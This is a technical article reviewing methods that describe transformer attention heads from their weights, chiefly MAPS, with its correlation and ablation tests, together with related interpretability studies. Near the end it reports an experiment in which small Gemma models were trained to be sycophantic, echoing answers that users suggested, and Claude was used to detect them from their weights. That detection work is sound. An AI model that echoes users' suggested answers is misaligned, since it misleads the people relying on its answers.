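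On the language question, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, including for the networks trained on Python and Japanese. Kundu thinks Claude had too little evidence and gave the answer it expected to be most likely in general. Querying a model several times may therefore not reveal its mistakes, since repeating this question would have produced perfect agreement on a wrong answer for two of the three networks. Claude's stated confidence was more informative, at only 0.3 to 0.4, but it isn't dependable either. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude mistook several control policies for one that lands a spacecraft, and its confidence in those wrong answers averaged about 0.82.

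Kundu also included ten untrained networks across his experiments as a control, and Claude recognized all ten as untrained. This was probably easier than recognizing a trained head with no visible pattern, because random starting weights have distinctive statistics. A similar control would still be useful for MAPS. Elhelo and Geva had already generated random matrices to test their predefined relations, and found that almost none of them passed as real heads. Sending GPT-4o the salient mappings of such matrices would show how often it finds a pattern in weights that were never trained. Another control would be to shuffle the targets among the salient tokens in the lists from real heads. If GPT-4o gives the same description after the shuffle, that description can't depend on which input leads to which output.

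## Whether the descriptions match what heads do when the model runs

The students who judged GPT-4o's descriptions compared them with lists of tokens, not with the heads' behaviour. They could confirm that the list for head 15.3 of Pythia 6.9B pairs historical figures with years, but not that the head promotes years when the model processes text about Napoleon. The behavioural evidence comes from the predefined relations, which Elhelo and Geva tested by running the models.

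### Scoring a relation

A head's relation score is the share of a relation's token pairs whose target is among the k top-scoring tokens in the source's row. For GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva set k to 1 for copying words and copying names, and to 10 for all other relations. They treat a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. Pythia's country-to-capital list has 32 pairs, so a head qualifies if at least five capitals are among the ten top-scoring tokens in their countries' rows.

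This criterion is easy to meet, and related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a matrix with no particular function might meet it. To check, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices whose entries had the same mean and standard deviation as those of the real heads in each layer. No random matrix qualified for any relation in Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices qualified, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. The random matrices weren't perfectly matched to the heads, because a matrix with independent random entries uses every dimension of the residual stream, while a head in GPT-2 xl writes to at most 64. But that difference seems unlikely to explain the gap between 250 and 5.

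### Comparing the table with what heads write

Elhelo and Geva then put each source token at the end of a short prompt, such as "This is a document about England". They recorded what every head wrote at that position, multiplied it by U, and counted how often the target (here "London") was in the top k. This gave each head a second score, measured while the model ran. They correlated this score with the relation score across all the heads in the model. They did this once with each head's attention restricted to the source token, and once with its normal attention.

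| Relation | GPT-2 xl, source token only | GPT-2 xl, normal attention | Pythia 6.9B, source token only | Pythia 6.9B, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Year to next year | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Copying names | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Copying words | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Word to last letter | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

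The comparison restricts attention to the source token, so it tests the simplifications behind the table, mainly the assumption that the residual stream at "England" still resembles the embedding of "England". The assumption holds up well. For these two models, 27 of the 33 correlations are above 0.85. Several of the others are for relations that hardly any head implements, such as last letters, on which the best head in GPT-2 xl scores only 0.05.

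Normal attention lowers nearly all the correlations. The correlation for copying in Pythia falls from 0.88 to 0.45, since a head can't copy "England" if it is attending to another word in the prompt. The drop is much smaller in Llama-3.1 8B, where the correlation for copying goes from 0.76 to 0.73.

The scores may still be inaccurate for some heads despite these correlations. Only 60 heads in GPT-2 xl qualify for the country-to-capital relation, so a small group that scores high on both measures can account for most of the correlation. The two scores can also be correlated without being equal.

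Many names take up more than one token. The embedding of the last token then doesn't identify the country or person, so the head has to use a representation built by earlier layers. Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison with such names for 11 relations in GPT-2 xl and two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower, and in the rest it fell by at most 0.13. This is good evidence that the mappings aren't limited to single-token words. But some of the 53 correlations were already weak for single tokens. For example, the correlation for copying in Pythia 6.9B, with normal attention, went from 0.34 to 0.32.

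### Removing the heads

A head might write "Paris" into the stream without any effect on the model's answer. To test whether the heads matter, Elhelo and Geva gave the models tasks that need a relation, such as completing "The capital of Egypt is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. They kept adding heads until accuracy reached zero or they hit a limit, which was 150 heads for most models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and also tested whether removing the relation's heads damaged other tasks. This table gives accuracy for some of the results:

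| Model and relation | Heads removed | Before | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, country to capital | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| GPT-2 xl, country to capital | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| GPT-2 xl, object to category | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
| Pythia 6.9B, adjective to comparative | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68, 0.51 |
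| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

The results for capitals are very clear. In both models, the heads that MAPS picked were necessary for naming capitals but not for an unrelated task. The results for categories (tiger to animal) are less clear, because removing the 99 heads that MAPS picked also cut accuracy on an unrelated task from 0.71 to 0.41. For 7 of the 20 relations tested in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva had no suitable unrelated task, so the only comparison is with random heads. That comparison is weaker because they didn't draw the random heads from the same layers, and heads in some layers may matter more for any task.

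Removing 154 heads from Llama-3.1 70B had no effect on its choice of pronouns. Other heads or the MLP layers may perform the same function. The prompt also contains worked examples ending in "she", "he", "they" and "it", so the model could get the right pronoun from those. Elhelo and Geva removed each head's output only at the last position of the prompt, so anything a head contributed at earlier positions remained.

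### Known heads, and one that depends on the prompt

Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose which person to name next, found three heads that copy names and two that suppress them. MAPS identified all five. Wang and colleagues had also multiplied the weights of the circuit's heads out into the vocabulary, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. But Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to every head and found 21 more that copy names. Six of these were already known as backups, which take over when someone switches off the main heads. MAPS missed one backup that copies names and one that suppresses them. In GPT-2 medium, it found all the heads that an earlier study had linked to capitals, and 15 others.

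When Elhelo and Geva restricted attention to the name, the correlation between the two scores for the extra heads was 0.94, which suggests that these heads do copy names. But without that restriction, they may not always attend to the name. For example, head 8.11 of GPT-2 small has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names, but its measured score is only 0.23 when the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name. The measured score is 0.92 when the prompt lists names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

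The head's weights are the same in both cases, but the second prompt is much more likely to make it attend to the name. A high relation score therefore means that a head can copy names, but not that it usually does.

### How much of this carries over to the descriptions

Open-ended MAPS uses the same kind of table, so the correlations make it more likely that the rows given to GPT-4o reflect what the heads write when they attend to those tokens. This evidence supports the method, but it is indirect.

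The 250 heads that implement a predefined relation are 21% of the heads in GPT-2 xl, while GPT-4o described patterns for 62% of the heads in the two models together, so many of those descriptions resemble no relation that was tested. The relation lists also consist of ordinary words and names, whereas the most salient tokens include fragments such as "psori" and "afka", for which Elhelo and Geva report no correlations. They also may not have prepared the embeddings in the same way for the open-ended runs.

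More importantly, they report no ablation, prediction test or random-weight control for the descriptions themselves. All three would be feasible. One could remove head 15.3 and see whether Pythia gets worse at dating historical events. One could also use the head's description to predict what it will promote for a name that isn't on its list, such as "Bismarck", and run the model to check.

### What the mapping table leaves out

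MAPS's biggest omission is W_QK, and the rhyme-matching head isn't the only one whose table would show little more than copying. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied for its role in answering multiple-choice questions. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In the examples they analysed, the value-output side always copied the content stored at the attended token, while the query-key side matched content that the model had marked as relevant with places where it was about to produce such content. They think this may be a single general function, but they aren't sure.

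The table also has no rows for positions or phrases, so it can't represent "attend to the previous token", and Elhelo and Geva expect it to miss idioms as well. This limit comes from using token pairs, not from reading weights. Kundu also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find the heads that attend to the previous character in his three small networks. Claude was right in nine of ten runs on the networks trained on English and romanised Japanese, but it never found the strongest such head in the Python network.

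Bias terms are probably a smaller problem. Attention weights add up to one, so the value bias adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the head attends to. It can't map "France" to "Paris", though it can move tokens into or out of the top ten in every row. The outputs that Elhelo and Geva recorded include this bias, and the correlations with the tables are still high.

The vocabulary describes the early layers poorly, so Elhelo and Geva suggest learning a linear map from those layers to the vocabulary, or inserting an early representation into another run of the model and having the model generate a description of it. Either would require running the model, which would make MAPS less simple.

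### Tests the descriptions could face

Other researchers have built suitable tests, mostly for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) score each description twice. For the input score, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model under study writes, then do the same with two random features. Another language model picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

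Descriptions based on activating text did better on inputs than those based on the vocabulary, but worse on outputs. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the text-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71% of the vocabulary-based ones. Combining the two sources generally worked best. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither source alone would have revealed this connection. The vocabulary-based descriptions did worse on outputs in early layers, as one would expect from the results with MAPS.

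GPT-4o's replies contain a sentence about a head's inputs and another about its mappings, so both tests could apply. A head has no single activation value, but the length of the vector it writes could take its place.

A head with several functions is harder to check, because a one-sentence description can pass a test for one function and omit the rest. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) addresses this problem for neurons with a method called ROTATE. It rotates a neuron's weight vector until the vector's scores over the vocabulary concentrate on a few tokens, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks those tokens and repeats the rotation to find the next "channel". Finding channels this way requires no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues used activating text as well as the top tokens when they had a language model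 describe the channels.

The channels did well when Avrahamy and colleagues tested them by running the models. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. On the output side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87% to 90% in text that the model generated from the neuron's weights. This is encouraging for MAPS because it shows that lists of vocabulary tokens can separate functions that are separate in the model. But they didn't try ROTATE on heads, and a head in GPT-2 xl can write in 64 directions, while a neuron writes in only one.

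The nearest equivalent for heads is the work of Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They took the three strongest singular vectors on the query, key and value sides of every head in Llama 3.2-1B, and had a language model describe the text that activates each one. They then scored the descriptions by how well they predict which other passages activate the vector, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random guessing gets 0.14. In head 25 of layer 11, the descriptions scored 0.96 for a query direction about festivals and 1.00 for the matching key direction, about months and holidays. Together these directions make the head attend from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting the strength of the pair to zero weakened that attention. The head's strongest query direction instead responds to phrases such as "from" followed by a place.

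Many other vectors scored zero. Cho and colleagues also warn against treating the high scores as proof that the vectors are meaningful, because other researchers have found that automatic methods produce plausible explanations even for random features. This finding makes the lack of a random-weight control for GPT-4o's descriptions more serious, especially since the human judges saw no pattern in about a quarter of the heads for which GPT-4o described one.

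Luger and colleagues' head for line widths, years and long words shows how much even a careful description can miss. Its internal activations fall into three clusters, one for each function, so the functions seem to be distinct. Yet when Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that nothing in the examples had suggested. As a stricter test, they propose splitting such a head into three simpler ones and checking that together these reproduce the original.

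In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of where a head attends and had it explain the head by writing a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They then replaced the head's real attention pattern with the program's output. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% with only 5% to 10% of the heads replaced.

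Two of their controls would be useful for MAPS. First, they compared replacing a head with a program to deleting the head. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the results were indistinguishable for roughly the first quarter of heads. Many of those heads seem to attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so a program can replace them successfully without explaining much. Second, they tried every program on every head. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 small, a program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own. A GPT-4o description that fits another head's mappings just as well isn't very informative, and swapping descriptions between heads would be an easy way to check for this.

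Hayes and colleagues use programs to replace a head's attention pattern, which MAPS does not analyze, and keep the head's value-output matrix. A program and a set of salient mappings could therefore, in principle, be combined to describe the same head.

A newer model might write better descriptions, but Kundu's results suggest that its descriptions would still need these tests. Claude made wrong guesses about the languages in training data, and it also wrongly guessed "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs on small image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles.

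In another experiment, Kundu trained three pairs of small Gemma models. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude built something very close to a mapping table for each head and measured how strongly the head copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". Claude used these measurements to pick out the sycophantic model in all six runs.

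Claude also proposed which heads were responsible, all of them in late layers. Kundu checked whether these heads paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one, and none met his threshold. When Claude was also given attention patterns, it named different heads, in earlier layers, and all passed. The late heads may still do the copying. A test of attention can't rule that out, and Kundu didn't test it by removing them.
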